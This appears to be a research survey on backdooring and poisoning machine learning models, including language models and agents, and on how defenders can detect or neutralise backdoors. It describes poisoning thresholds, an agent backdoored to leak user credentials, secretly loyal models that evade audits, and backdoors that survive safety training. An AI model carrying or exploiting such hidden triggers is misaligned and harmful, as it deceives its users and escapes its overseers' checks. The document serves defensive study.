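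The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and the result held as they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

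Getting text into a training set doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle either. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can inject text at scale through public discussion interfaces on other people's websites, and developed a way to estimate how much of it survives crawling and filtering. A survey, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), cites an earlier estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, or some 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images, would cost around $60.

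### What a constant number does to the balance

If the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, the attacker's work stays the same as models grow, while the defender has more text to check. The attacker also has more places to put those documents. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, a defender who relies on screening has to invest more just to keep the attacker's chance of success the same.

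If a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant 2,500. A filter that catches 99% raises the number to 25,000, which is a real deterrent. But suppose the corpus for the 13-billion-parameter model consists of documents about as long as the poisoned ones. It then holds about 155 million documents, and a filter that wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand produces 155,000 false alarms alongside the 250 real ones. A developer can throw away everything the filter flags and lose little training data, but someone who wants to know whether an attack took place has the much harder task of telling the real ones from the false alarms.

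Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that a language model could pick out poisoned fine-tuning examples that black-box audits of the trained model had missed, though its precision fell as the share of poison in the data shrank. The smallest share they tested was still about 3%, thousands of times higher than in the pretraining experiments.

Judging examples one at a time may also miss the danger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, report that a small set of poisoned examples can fail to teach a backdoor on its own but teach it reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. They argue that the clean examples show the model which feature is the trigger.

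The defender does have two advantages. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker must commit to the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Kaneko's argument also applies especially to backdoors that need few poisoned documents. If 250 examples are enough to install a rule, 250 labelled examples are enough to reconstruct it. With a trigger as simple as one fixed phrase, a single poisoned document might be enough, so a defender who finds even some of the poisoned documents can learn a lot from them.

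### How far the number carries over

The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent (a model that can run commands on a user's computer) to leak the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. Over 161 training runs, they varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately. The number of poisoned examples again mattered, rather than their share of the data, but the threshold was higher. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor, and success became common only from about 1,000.

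They also found an upper limit on the share of poisoned data. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model tended to leak credentials without the trigger, which would make the backdoor easy to notice. Of the 36 successful backdoors with at least as much clean data as poison, 31 fired on no more than 2% of ordinary prompts, compared with only 7 of the 27 with more poison than clean data. This fits Clarke and colleagues' finding, since in both cases the clean data teaches the model when to behave normally.

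A larger gap in the 2025 work was that Souly and colleagues hadn't tested whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, took models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters through the whole training process and poisoned only the pretraining data. The backdoor survived the later training and made the finished agent run a harmful command.

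How well the backdoor survived training depended heavily on the trigger and the amount of poison. When 0.1% of the data (about 500,000 documents) was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of prompts, and the smallest did so on 13%. With a rare string as the trigger, the rate for the largest model was about 10%. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rate was 1.4% in a single training run. So a backdoor that carries out an action and survives realistic training seems to need far more than 250 documents to be dependable, at least at these model sizes. Success rose with model size, but all three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment doesn't test whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the training data grows along with the model.

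Some theoretical work helps explain why dilution has a weak effect. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) analysed a single artificial neuron trained on a poisoned mixture of random data. The trigger strength required grows as 1/√π, where π is the share of poisoned data, if the neuron can't adapt its internal features, but only as π^(−1/4) if it can. Cutting the poisoned share 10,000-fold therefore requires a trigger 100 times as strong in the first case and 10 times as strong in the second. A single neuron is much simpler than a language model, and the share still matters a little even in the second case. But the result suggests that the ability to learn features, which makes modern networks useful, also makes them easier to poison.

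None of these experiments tested a model with more than 13 billion parameters. The trend up to that size gives developers of much larger models good reason to worry, but it doesn't provide a figure they can use for planning.

### When the attacker is an insider

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, draws the contrast with outsiders plainly.

An outsider has to keep the share of poisoned data small to avoid alerting whoever builds the model, and researchers have mostly tested defences at shares of 5% or less. A malicious builder can poison as much of the data as they like, so *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) treats high shares as a separate stress test for defences. The builder also controls the random numbers and the weights, and the cryptographic guarantees require that control.

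Davidson and colleagues (2025) describe who might want such access. Their concern is *secret loyalties*, in which a model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group while appearing to work normally. In Lamerton and Roger's summary of the argument, secret loyalties to institutional leaders are a key risk factor for AI-assisted coups. A leader planning a coup may have authority over the people who train the model, and so wouldn't need to plant data on the web for a crawler to collect.

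A loyalty is also harder for an attacker to install than a fixed response to a fixed trigger. The model has to recognise many situations in which it could help its principal, and work out how to do so in each. When Lamerton and Roger trained small models to have a narrow version of such a loyalty, the models learned it much more slowly than an ordinary backdoor, which needed fewer than 1,000 examples. Hu and colleagues likewise leave open whether poisoned pretraining data can durably plant behaviour that goes beyond a memorised string. Both points suggest that an outsider would struggle to install a useful loyalty and that an insider is the more plausible source.

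However, an insider doesn't automatically get every guarantee in the table. The proofs of white-box undetectability cover only shallow networks or networks that meet unusual conditions, so they don't apply to a secretly loyal language model. A signature checker could hide a secret loyalty in a model of any size, but it is proven undetectable only to evaluators who can't see the weights. A junior employee would have to get such a change past colleagues who can see them.

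Colleagues could also block some of the ways an insider might plant a backdoor. If somebody else supplies the random numbers for training and can confirm that the run used them, the insider can't hide a backdoor in that randomness. Requiring several people to approve any edit to the weights makes direct tampering harder. These controls work best against a lone employee. They protect much less against an attacker who runs the company, because that person can overrule colleagues and decide whether an outside evaluator sees the weights, the training data or only the model's answers.

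## Can a trigger be caught at the moment it is used?

An evaluator who can't trigger a backdoor may still be able to observe someone else triggering it. Snoogle earns nothing from its backdoor until a customer submits a doctored application, and the bank can examine that application before acting on the classifier's output.

Inspecting a model in advance requires a search. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers image classifiers whose trigger is a patch, a set of fixed pixel values that forces one answer whatever the rest of the picture shows. The inspector has to find out whether such a patch exists. For ReLU networks, this is as hard as any question of the form "is there an x that works for every y?", a class of problems called Σ₂ᴾ. Nobody expects an efficient method that works on all such networks. An inspector who guessed the right patch would still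 have to confirm that it worked on every picture. A runtime defender doesn't have to search for the patch, because any patch an attacker uses is already in the picture.

A defender can also benefit simply from acting after the attacker. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) constructed a task on which a defender who keeps computing after seeing the attacker's inputs can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. The proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions and a task designed for the purpose. It also concerns inputs that fool a model without a backdoor, so it supports runtime detection of backdoors only indirectly.

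### The game

Christiano and colleagues model runtime detection as a game about functions that output 0 or 1. Both sides know the class F that the functions come from, such as all networks of a certain design.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of ordinary inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A referee draws a trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but it may disagree with f on at most a share ε of the inputs in D.
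4. The referee tosses a coin. On heads, the defender receives f and a fresh random input. On tails, the defender receives f* and x*.
5. The defender says which it was.

The defender has white-box access to the function and can run it on further inputs drawn from D, but never sees the other function of the pair. A defender who guesses wins half the time. Christiano and colleagues call F ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a method that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

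These rules give the attacker a lot of control, including the choice of the original model and the ordinary inputs. But the attacker can change the model only once and can't tamper with the monitoring that follows.

### Why the trigger has to be random

The attacker's main handicap is that the trigger is drawn at random in step 2. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the group behind the game, explains why. An attacker free to choose the trigger could take two functions that agree almost everywhere, pick an input on which they disagree, and call either function the original. The defender couldn't tell which one had been tampered with.

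This can happen even with very simple functions, such as digital locks that each open for exactly one n-bit password. The attacker picks two random passwords, a and b. The original lock opens for a, and the backdoored lock opens for b. The two locks differ on only these two of the 2ⁿ possible passwords. The trigger is a, and the "backdoor" is that a no longer works.

On both heads and tails, the defender sees a lock with a random password and an unrelated random string that doesn't open it. On tails, the password is b and the string is a. Even a defender with unlimited computing power therefore can't do better than guess how the coin landed. Christiano and colleagues make a small adjustment for the rare case in which the random string on heads happens to be the password. In their version, the referee still draws the trigger at random, but the attacker sees it before choosing the original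 lock, which has the same effect.

Under the actual rules, the attacker must commit to the original lock first. The trigger then almost certainly doesn't open that lock, so it has to open the backdoored one. If all passwords are equally likely, a defender can flag any input that opens the lock and will almost never be wrong.

Real attackers choose their triggers, as Khilar chose "Quartz ledger:". Someone who tampers with a model that other people built can't match the original model to the trigger, but can still look for an input on which the defender's method is unreliable. The theorems that follow don't cover an attacker who does this. ARC suggests studying other versions of the game. In one, the attacker may choose any trigger that meets a condition, but checking the condition takes a lot of computation. In another, the defender sees a record of the attacker's computations.

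### What unlimited computing power can achieve

The defender's chances depend on how flexible the class F is. Its *VC dimension* is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers. The class of locks has VC dimension 1, because for any password, some lock opens and another doesn't, but no lock opens for two passwords. A neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, according to ARC.

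If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Suppose the VC dimension is 10⁹, roughly that of a network with a billion parameters, and the backdoor changes one answer in a trillion, so that ε is 10⁻¹². The product is 0.001. Ignoring the constant, the defender wins 99.9% of the time.

In the full proof, the best confidence is at least 1 − 15 × VC × ε and at most 1 − ½ × (VC − 1) × ε, and never below one half. The table applies these bounds to a VC dimension of 10⁹ and adds the number of random tests an evaluator would need for a 95% chance of hitting a changed answer.

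| Share of answers changed, ε | Best confidence at runtime | Random tests needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10⁻⁹ | 50% | 3 billion |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 50% to 95% | 30 billion |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 85% to 99.5% | 300 billion |
| 10⁻¹² | 98.5% to 99.95% | 3 trillion |

Making triggers rarer hides them from random testing but makes them easier to catch at runtime. An attacker facing both defences might choose a trigger that occurs in about one input in a billion, which a runtime defender may still detect no better than by guessing. A service with ten million requests a day would then set off the trigger by accident about once every hundred days, though someone would still have to notice that the answer was wrong.

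### Learning the model again and taking a vote

The strategy behind the lower bound adapts work by Hanneke and colleagues on poisoned training data. The defender needs no clean copy of the model. The defender draws a limited number of ordinary inputs, labels them with the suspect model's answers, and uses them to predict the correct answer to the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh inputs and takes a majority vote. If the majority prediction differs from the suspect model's answer, the defender flags the input.

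This works because the backdoor changes so few answers. If each round uses about 1/(5ε) inputs, the chance that any of them has a changed answer is at most one in five. Most rounds therefore use only answers that the original model would also have given, and so predict the original model's answer. Larger samples would make each prediction more accurate but would also be more likely to include a changed answer. The defender can keep the samples small because the other rounds outvote the few that include a changed answer.

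These predictions are accurate only on average over ordinary inputs, so an attacker who could choose the trigger would look for an input that the relearned models get wrong.

The strategy also requires a huge amount of computation. With a VC dimension of 10⁹ and an ε of 10⁻¹², the proof uses about 200 billion inputs per round. It takes roughly 1,400 rounds to bring one part of the error, the chance that too many rounds include a changed answer, below 0.1%. The prediction method takes exponential time, so nobody could run it at that size. ARC argues that defences requiring this much computation are still worth studying because approximations that need less may work well, much as ordinary training approximates an optimal learner.

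False alarms are another problem. In the game, half the inputs the defender judges are triggers, while in a working service almost none are. With the same figures, the proof allows false alarms on up to 1% of ordinary inputs, or 100,000 a day for a service that receives ten million requests daily. That might be acceptable if a flagged request only goes to a slower check, but not if a person has to read each one.

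Christiano and colleagues also analyse a method they compare to squinting, which appears to need less computation. The defender picks a random function from F, strongly favouring functions close to the suspect one, and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. One draw is enough, and the guarantee is weaker only by a logarithmic factor. They consider this method more promising for real backdoors, partly because a defender could approximate it by slightly varying the suspect model's weights, without training a new model from scratch.

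### What an efficient defender can achieve

A class of functions is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can closely approximate any function in the class from random examples. If ε is small enough, an efficient defender can protect any such class by using that algorithm instead of the exponential-time method.

But defence doesn't always require learning. Suppose F is a list of 2ⁿ functions that each give random answers. A learner can't predict a random function from a modest number of examples. But any two functions on the list disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no f* close enough to f, and the defender wins by default. Christiano and colleagues also describe a version in which the attacker does have a permitted f*. In that version, each function has one listed exception, and the defender only has to check whether the suspicious input is that exception.

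The result is much worse for the defender with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates that can express essentially anything a neural network can. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing against every circuit of polynomial size.

The attack uses a pseudorandom function, whose answers look random to anyone without its secret key. The attacker can *puncture* the key at one input, producing a new key that gives the answer at every other input but doesn't reveal it at that one. The original function f is an obfuscated copy of the pseudorandom function. Once the referee has drawn x*, the attacker punctures the key at x*, hard-codes the wrong answer for that input, and obfuscates the result.

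Even with the trigger and the full circuit, the defender can't tell f from f*. The proof uses a third circuit, much as Kalavasis and colleagues' proof uses a third model. This circuit is made in the same way as f* but has the right answer written in, so it matches f on every input and obfuscation makes the two look alike. It differs from f* only in that written-in bit, and nobody who has only the punctured key can tell whether the bit is right or wrong, so it can't be told apart from f* either.

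This backdoor changes one answer out of 2ⁿ, so a defender with unlimited computing power would almost always catch it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) gives a related result for prompt filters. It constructs language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish adversarial prompts from harmless ones.

The circuit theorem rules out an efficient defence that works for all circuits, but we can conclude less from it about any particular model than it may seem. The attacker has to design the whole function, including an original that is already obfuscated and gives random-looking answers, which makes it very different from a loan classifier.

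The attack also works only if the defender doesn't know how the circuit was made. Anyone with the original, unpunctured key could compute the right answer for x* and see that the circuit's answer was wrong. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest giving defenders more information about how a function was made.

### Defences that look at the mechanism

Decision trees are one natural class for which the defender can do well without any learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached by checking k distinct bits receives a share 2⁻ᵏ of them. The defender counts the distinct bits the tree checks on the suspicious input and flags the input if the count is too high.

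Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor changes fewer than one answer in ten billion. The defender flags any input that needs 17 or more questions. Few ordinary inputs need that many, because 1,000 leaves at that depth would together receive less than 0.8% of inputs. The original tree therefore very probably answered x* within 16 questions.

If the backdoored tree also answered the trigger x* after checking at most 16 bits, the two trees' paths for x* would together fix at most 32 bits. At least one in every 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) would then follow both paths and get different answers from the two trees, which is a larger share than the attacker may change. The backdoored tree must therefore send x* to a deeper leaf, where the defender will flag it. The check takes about as long as running the tree once.

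Christiano and colleagues call a defence *mechanistic* if, like this one, it uses the way the model computes its answer. The hope is that a trigger must activate some part of the model that ordinary inputs rarely activate.

It is hard to extend this idea even to simple logical formulas. A natural method would be to look at every AND and OR in the formula and flag the input if any of them receives an unusual combination of values. Thomas Read found a counterexample. The original formula is true when the last two of its n variables are both true:

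f = xₙ AND xₙ₋₁

The backdoored formula is also true when the first n − 1 variables are all true:

f* = (x₁ AND x₂ AND … AND xₙ₋₁) OR (xₙ AND xₙ₋₁)

The two disagree on only one input, in which every variable except the last is true. When the backdoor is written this way with 30 variables, the first bracket is true for only one random input in about 540 million, so the method would flag the trigger. But Read rewrote f* as a nested formula with exactly the same answers, in which every AND and OR receives each possible combination of values at least one time in eight, so the trigger produces nothing unusual at any single step. A defender might get around this by rewriting the formula first, but would need a method for finding a form that exposes the trigger.

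It is an open question whether efficient defenders can protect formulas in general. Formulas of polynomial size are equivalent to shallow circuits, whose depth grows only as the logarithm of the input's size. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn them, so the learn-and-vote strategy doesn't help. The obfuscation theorem concerns circuits with no limit on depth, so it doesn't settle the shallow case. If efficient defenders can protect formulas, then formulas are a natural class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues call finding such a class a central challenge for later work. No answer appears to have been published by October 2026.

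### Runtime detectors for neural networks

Researchers have tried to apply the same idea to neural networks, and call this *mechanistic anomaly detection*. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) starts from a trusted set of inputs on which the model behaves normally. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much two examples depend on the same parameters, to test whether a new output comes from the same internal mechanisms as the trusted examples.

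Results on language models have been mixed. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors built from many combinations of internal features and scoring rules. Some separated normal from anomalous cases well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They concluded that the technique may be useful in low-stakes settings but probably needs to improve before anyone relies on it in high-stakes ones.

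This is difficult partly because nobody can yet reliably divide a network into mechanisms. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a leading family of methods can identify which features are active on an input, but not which mechanisms are. A defender may not need to understand what each mechanism does if they can tell which ones are unusual. But an unusual mechanism isn't proof of a trigger, because a new kind of harmless request may also use parts of the model that the trusted examples never did.

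Other detectors compare the suspect model with a second one. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses a common method for speeding up language models, in which a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the large target model accepts or rejects them. When a trigger sets off a backdoor, the target tends to reject the draft's proposals, so the detector raises an alarm if the acceptance rate is low. The main experiments used backdoors that almost always fired. At most 0.3% of triggered queries failed to set off the backdoor and therefore looked normal. False alarms came mainly from ordinary queries on which the draft predicted the target badly.

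Like the learn-and-vote strategy, this approach needs a comparison model without the backdoor. If the draft model has learned the same response to the same trigger, the two models' outputs will match and the detector may miss the attack. A customer who gets both models from Snoogle would therefore have little reason to trust the detector. Learn-and-vote avoids this problem by using training samples so small that each is unlikely to contain a changed answer.

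In a later personal account of ARC's work, one of its researchers says the group has mostly set aside mechanistic anomaly detection, and that nobody has managed to state the method's central hope as a precise mathematical conjecture. ARC now plans to watch a model during training and record new structure as it forms, because in the worst case obfuscation could make a finished model's weights unreadable. This would require access to the whole training run, which a customer who receives only the finished weights doesn't have.

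## Can a hidden behaviour be made harmless without being found?

A customer who has only a model's finished weights may never learn whether they contain a backdoor. But the undetectability theorems cover only detection. They don't rule out treating every model as if it had a backdoor, and changing or querying it in a way that would make any backdoor useless.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give this reply to the 2022 theorems. They credit the comparison with handwashing to Or Zamir, who helped prove those theorems. In their version, the soap is a technique from the 1980s for correcting programs that are sometimes wrong.

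### Correcting a program without finding its errors

Suppose a program P adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n, which means it counts around a clock face with n hours. It is right on 85% of inputs and gives arbitrary wrong answers on the other 15%, which are scattered at random. A user who wants x + y can avoid asking for it directly. The user picks a random number u and computes

C(x, +, y) = P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u))

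If the sum is 7 + 8 on a 12-hour clock and the random number u is 5, the first call gives 7 + 5 = 0 and the second gives 8 − 5 = 3. The third adds these results, which cancels out the random number and gives 3. This is correct because 15 is three hours past 12.

One run makes three calls to P. All three are right about 0.85³ = 61% of the time, so a run goes wrong at most about 39% of the time. That is worse than calling P once but still below one half, so the user can repeat the run with fresh random numbers and take the most common answer. Even if every failed run gave the same wrong answer, a majority of 101 runs would be wrong only about 1% of the time, and a majority of 501 runs about once in ten million. The user never looks inside P or learns which inputs it gets wrong.

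A malicious supplier, however, wouldn't scatter the errors at random. Suppose P is wrong whenever the first number in an addition is 7. This affects only one addition in n, but it makes the first call wrong in every run that tries to compute 7 + y. To be safe whichever input the attacker corrupts, the user needs each question to be spread over all possible inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues design their methods to use such questions.

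### What counts as a clean model

They define a backdoor very broadly, as any procedure by which an attacker picks, for malicious reasons, one of the many functions that have a low error rate on ordinary inputs. This covers both Snoogle's secret signatures and a model that simply approves everyone on a secret list.

Cleaning succeeds if the attacker's choice of model makes no difference to the result. More precisely, the correct answers alone must determine a range of acceptable clean models. Whichever accurate model the supplier hands over, the cleaning procedure must return a model practically indistinguishable from a random draw from that range. The cleaned model can still make mistakes, but the attacker won't have chosen them.

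The procedure needs the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the customer can check. Measuring an error rate of around 1% closely enough takes on the order of 10,000 labelled examples. The correct answers must also have a known kind of structure, which the customer usually has to assume. That structure depends on the world, for example on which borrowers repay their loans, so Snoogle can't change it by tampering with a model. The customer doesn't have to assume anything about the model beyond its average accuracy.

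Finally, cleaning has to cost less than training a new model. Otherwise the customer could throw the suspect model away and start again.

This setting reverses the roles in Christiano and colleagues' runtime-detection game, because neither player chooses the correct answers and the attacker can pick the trigger.

### Which tasks have enough structure

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues distinguish *global* mitigation, which produces a whole clean model, from *local* mitigation, which produces a clean answer to one input at a time. They prove results for three families of correct answers, in each case assuming that inputs are spread evenly over their possible range.

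| Correct answers are close to | Kind of mitigation | Fresh labelled examples | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A Fourier-heavy function | Global | Needed | The suspect model must almost never be wrong |
| A linear function of n inputs | Local | Not needed in the basic version | Small errors grow about n-fold |
| A polynomial of degree d | Local | Not needed | Small errors grow up to about (nd²)ᵈ-fold |

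#### Fourier-heavy functions

Each yes-or-no fact about an input can be written as +1 or −1. A *parity* is the product of some subset of these numbers, and every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities. A function is *Fourier-heavy* if every nonzero weight is at least some threshold τ in size. If a function's output is always +1 or −1, the squares of its weights add up to 1, so at most 1/τ² weights can be nonzero, which is 100 when τ = 0.1. Shallow decision trees are Fourier-heavy, and so are functions that depend on only a few of these facts.

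The defender queries the suspect model using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which lists the parities with large weights in any function. The defender then discards the model and estimates the weight of each listed parity from fresh labelled examples. The suspect model therefore contributes only the list, and the attacker has no way to alter that list because, if the model is accurate enough, each of its weights is within τ/3 of the correct one. A cutoff of τ/2 then separates the weights that should be zero from those that should be τ or more.

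Cleaning a supplier's model can take far less work than learning one from scratch. For decision trees with n inputs and a depth of about log n, a standard method of learning from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps, or around 10³⁰ for 1,000 inputs. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn from random examples even when the function depends on only log n of its inputs. Cleaning takes polynomial time, so the customer can remove the supplier's influence and still benefit from the supplier's work.

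But the accuracy condition is strict. For a yes-or-no classifier, the theorem requires an error rate of at most (τ/12)², which is one in 14,400 when τ is 0.1. Since τ can't exceed 1, the theorem never applies to a classifier that is wrong more than about 0.7% of the time. The work on oblivious defence opens with the example of a tax-fraud classifier that is 90% accurate, far below the accuracy the theorem requires. The constant might improve, but Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues argue that their technique needs an error rate below roughly τ².

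#### Linear functions and polynomials

Now suppose the bank wants a number, such as the expected loss on a loan, and that the correct number is close to a weighted sum of the applicant's details. To get a clean answer for an application x\*, the bank picks two random points that lie on a straight line with x\*. It runs the model on those two points, draws a line through the answers and reads off the value at x\*. It repeats this several times and takes the median.

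The two points depend on each other, but the bank chooses them so that each one, taken alone, is equally likely to be any input in the range. Each is therefore very unlikely to be an input that Snoogle has corrupted, even if Snoogle chose x\*. The simpler method of splitting x\* into a random u and x\* − u fails because x\* − u depends on the attacker's choice and may not be a possible application.

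The errors grow with the number of details per applicant, although the number of queries doesn't. Only 2⁻ⁿ of an n-dimensional ball's volume lies within half its radius, so the random points usually fall far from an x\* at the centre, and extending the line magnifies small errors. With 100 details per applicant, a bank that wants an answer to within $1,000 needs a model that is already right to within 50 cents on most inputs. The attacker can still choose where the answer falls within that $1,000 margin. A second version of the method prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down, but it needs some labelled examples and assumes that the noise in the correct answers is harmless.

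It isn't clear that a bank would want the linear method, since fitting a new linear model takes a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of details about each loan, and most banks have more than a few hundred past loans. The advantage over fitting a new model is larger for polynomials. A cubic in 100 variables has up to 176,851 coefficients, while the local method needs no labelled examples and only a few queries per run. But the local method can magnify errors by a factor of about 700 million, ignoring constant factors. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that error growth of this general kind is unavoidable in a closely related setting.

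### Why this doesn't yet help with language models

Querying the model is more useful than collecting about the same number of labelled examples only if the correct answers follow some pattern. Without a pattern, the model's answer to one question gives the defender no information about any other. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also draw on a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman, which implies that, without assumptions about how inputs are distributed, querying even a perfectly honest model doesn't make learning much easier. So no cleaning procedure that treats the model as a black box can beat retraining on every task. They leave open whether a procedure that reads the weights could do better.

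Nobody has identified a suitable structure in open-ended language. Self-correction would require turning a request such as "draft a reply to this complaint" into several random-looking requests whose answers combine into a good reply to the original. A majority vote also needs correct answers to agree, but two good replies can have almost no sentences in common. Gluch and colleagues face the same problem in their work on inputs that fool models nobody has tampered with. Their defence for classifiers treats disagreement between two models as a sign of error, which does not work when a question has many valid answers.

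On some tasks, a backdoor also can't be removed with only a little computing power. Model owners may want this, because some plant a backdoor in their own model as a *watermark*, to prove later that a copy is theirs. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) defines an unremovable watermark as one that survives removal attempts by anyone with less than a certain amount of computing power. Such a person can't answer the owner's test questions correctly, even with the model in hand, or tell them from ordinary ones. Someone with more computing power can answer them by training a new model. The paper constructs such watermarks for some simple learning tasks. A malicious supplier could use the same construction on those tasks, and a customer without enough computing power to retrain the model couldn't remove the backdoor.

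### Averaging over similar inputs

*Randomised smoothing* places fewer requirements on the task. The defender makes several copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the model on them and averages the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed it in 2022 as a way to neutralise backdoors that work through small changes to the input.

If Snoogle's change to an application is much smaller than the noise, noisy copies of the doctored application look almost the same as noisy copies of the original, so the model's average answers for the two are nearly equal. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and the model's answers lie between 0 and 1, a change of length 0.1σ can move the average by at most 4 percentage points, however Snoogle designed the model, but a change of length 4σ can move it by up to 95 points.

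Averaging also blurs the model's legitimate distinctions, and more noise blurs them more. The smoothed model is guaranteed to stay accurate only if the correct answers vary gradually from one input to the next. The bank can at least measure on its own data how much accuracy is lost.

If Snoogle knows how much noise to expect, it can design a backdoor that uses changes too large for the noise to hide, or changes of a different type, such as large alterations to a few entries. The signature backdoor can still detect its signature in a noisy application if it uses an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that a message survives some corruption. The bank could add more noise, but Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the amount needed might make the classifier useless on honest applications. A very large change may be visible in other ways, so smoothing could still work alongside a check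 for strange-looking inputs.

Smoothing has another weakness if the attacker wants to help one particular applicant. Snoogle can corrupt the model's answers for every application close to that person's, so that the noisy copies all get the same wrong answer. These applications make up a negligible share of the total, so ordinary accuracy doesn't suffer. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out this flaw and note that an attacker can exploit it by poisoning the training data alone. Self-correction avoids the problem by asking the model about inputs from the whole range.

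### Training the backdoor away

Anyone with a language model's weights and some computing power can train the model further on clean data in the hope of disrupting any backdoor. *Gradient descent*, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the model's error on the training examples.

In theory, a supplier can prevent gradient descent from removing the signature backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any neural network can be rebuilt so that it gives the same outputs but no amount of gradient descent changes it. The new network has one extra layer and is larger by only a constant factor. It stores its weights redundantly, much as a message sent three times survives one misprint, so changing any single weight has no effect on the output. Gradient descent calculates the change to each weight from the estimated effect of changing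 that weight alone. Because that effect is always zero, no weight changes.

A network that can't learn anything would be easy to notice, though, because a customer who tried to fine-tune it would see no change. The theorem also doesn't cover a defender who changes many weights at once by some other method. As of 2022, it was an open question whether backdoors that are undetectable even to someone who has the weights could also survive gradient descent.

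#### What happened in experiments

Early results with language models favoured the defender. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023), Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues planted backdoors in models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters. A trigger word made the models give the attacker's chosen answer when asked to classify text, such as whether a film review was positive. About 500 steps of further training on ordinary web text removed the backdoor, compared with the 400,000 steps originally needed to train the models. Removal took no more steps when the attacker had spent longer installing the backdoor. Text from Wikipedia and published books worked about as well, which is useful because those sources are harder to poison.

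Customers who could only send prompts did much worse. The prompts that made the models most accurate also tended to make the backdoor most reliable, so a customer who tuned a prompt for accuracy would probably strengthen the attack. Putting the trigger word into the prompt's worked examples, with correct answers, weakened the backdoor, but a customer would have to know the trigger to do that.

Kandpal and colleagues limit their claim about 500 steps to backdoors inserted by their method. When inserting them, they penalised large changes to the original model's weights to preserve its other abilities, and this may have made the backdoors easier to undo.

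Hubinger and colleagues (2024) reported in *Sleeper Agents* that some backdoors in language models survived safety training, the stage at which developers teach a model to behave acceptably. Souly and colleagues (2025) and Hu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that also withstood further training, to varying degrees. So it is unsafe to assume that further training has removed a model's backdoors, even if the training was long and the data harmless.

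One likely reason is that training changes a model's weights only in response to the training examples. If none of them contains the trigger, training doesn't directly penalise the backdoor. The backdoor disappears only if training happens to change the weights it depends on.

#### Removed or only dormant?

Success is also hard to measure. The researchers in these experiments knew the trigger and could check whether it still worked, but a real defender usually can't. Even when a trigger no longer works, the backdoor can remain, as Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) showed with image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*.

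In one study, researchers cleaned backdoored classifiers with five established methods, and the triggers then rarely worked. They next trained each cleaned model for five passes over 1,000 images, only a few of which contained the trigger, and the backdoors quickly came back. In models cleaned with two of the best methods, the trigger now worked on average about 82% and 85% of the time. The same brief training didn't create a backdoor in models that had never had one, so the cleaned models must have kept some trace of theirs.

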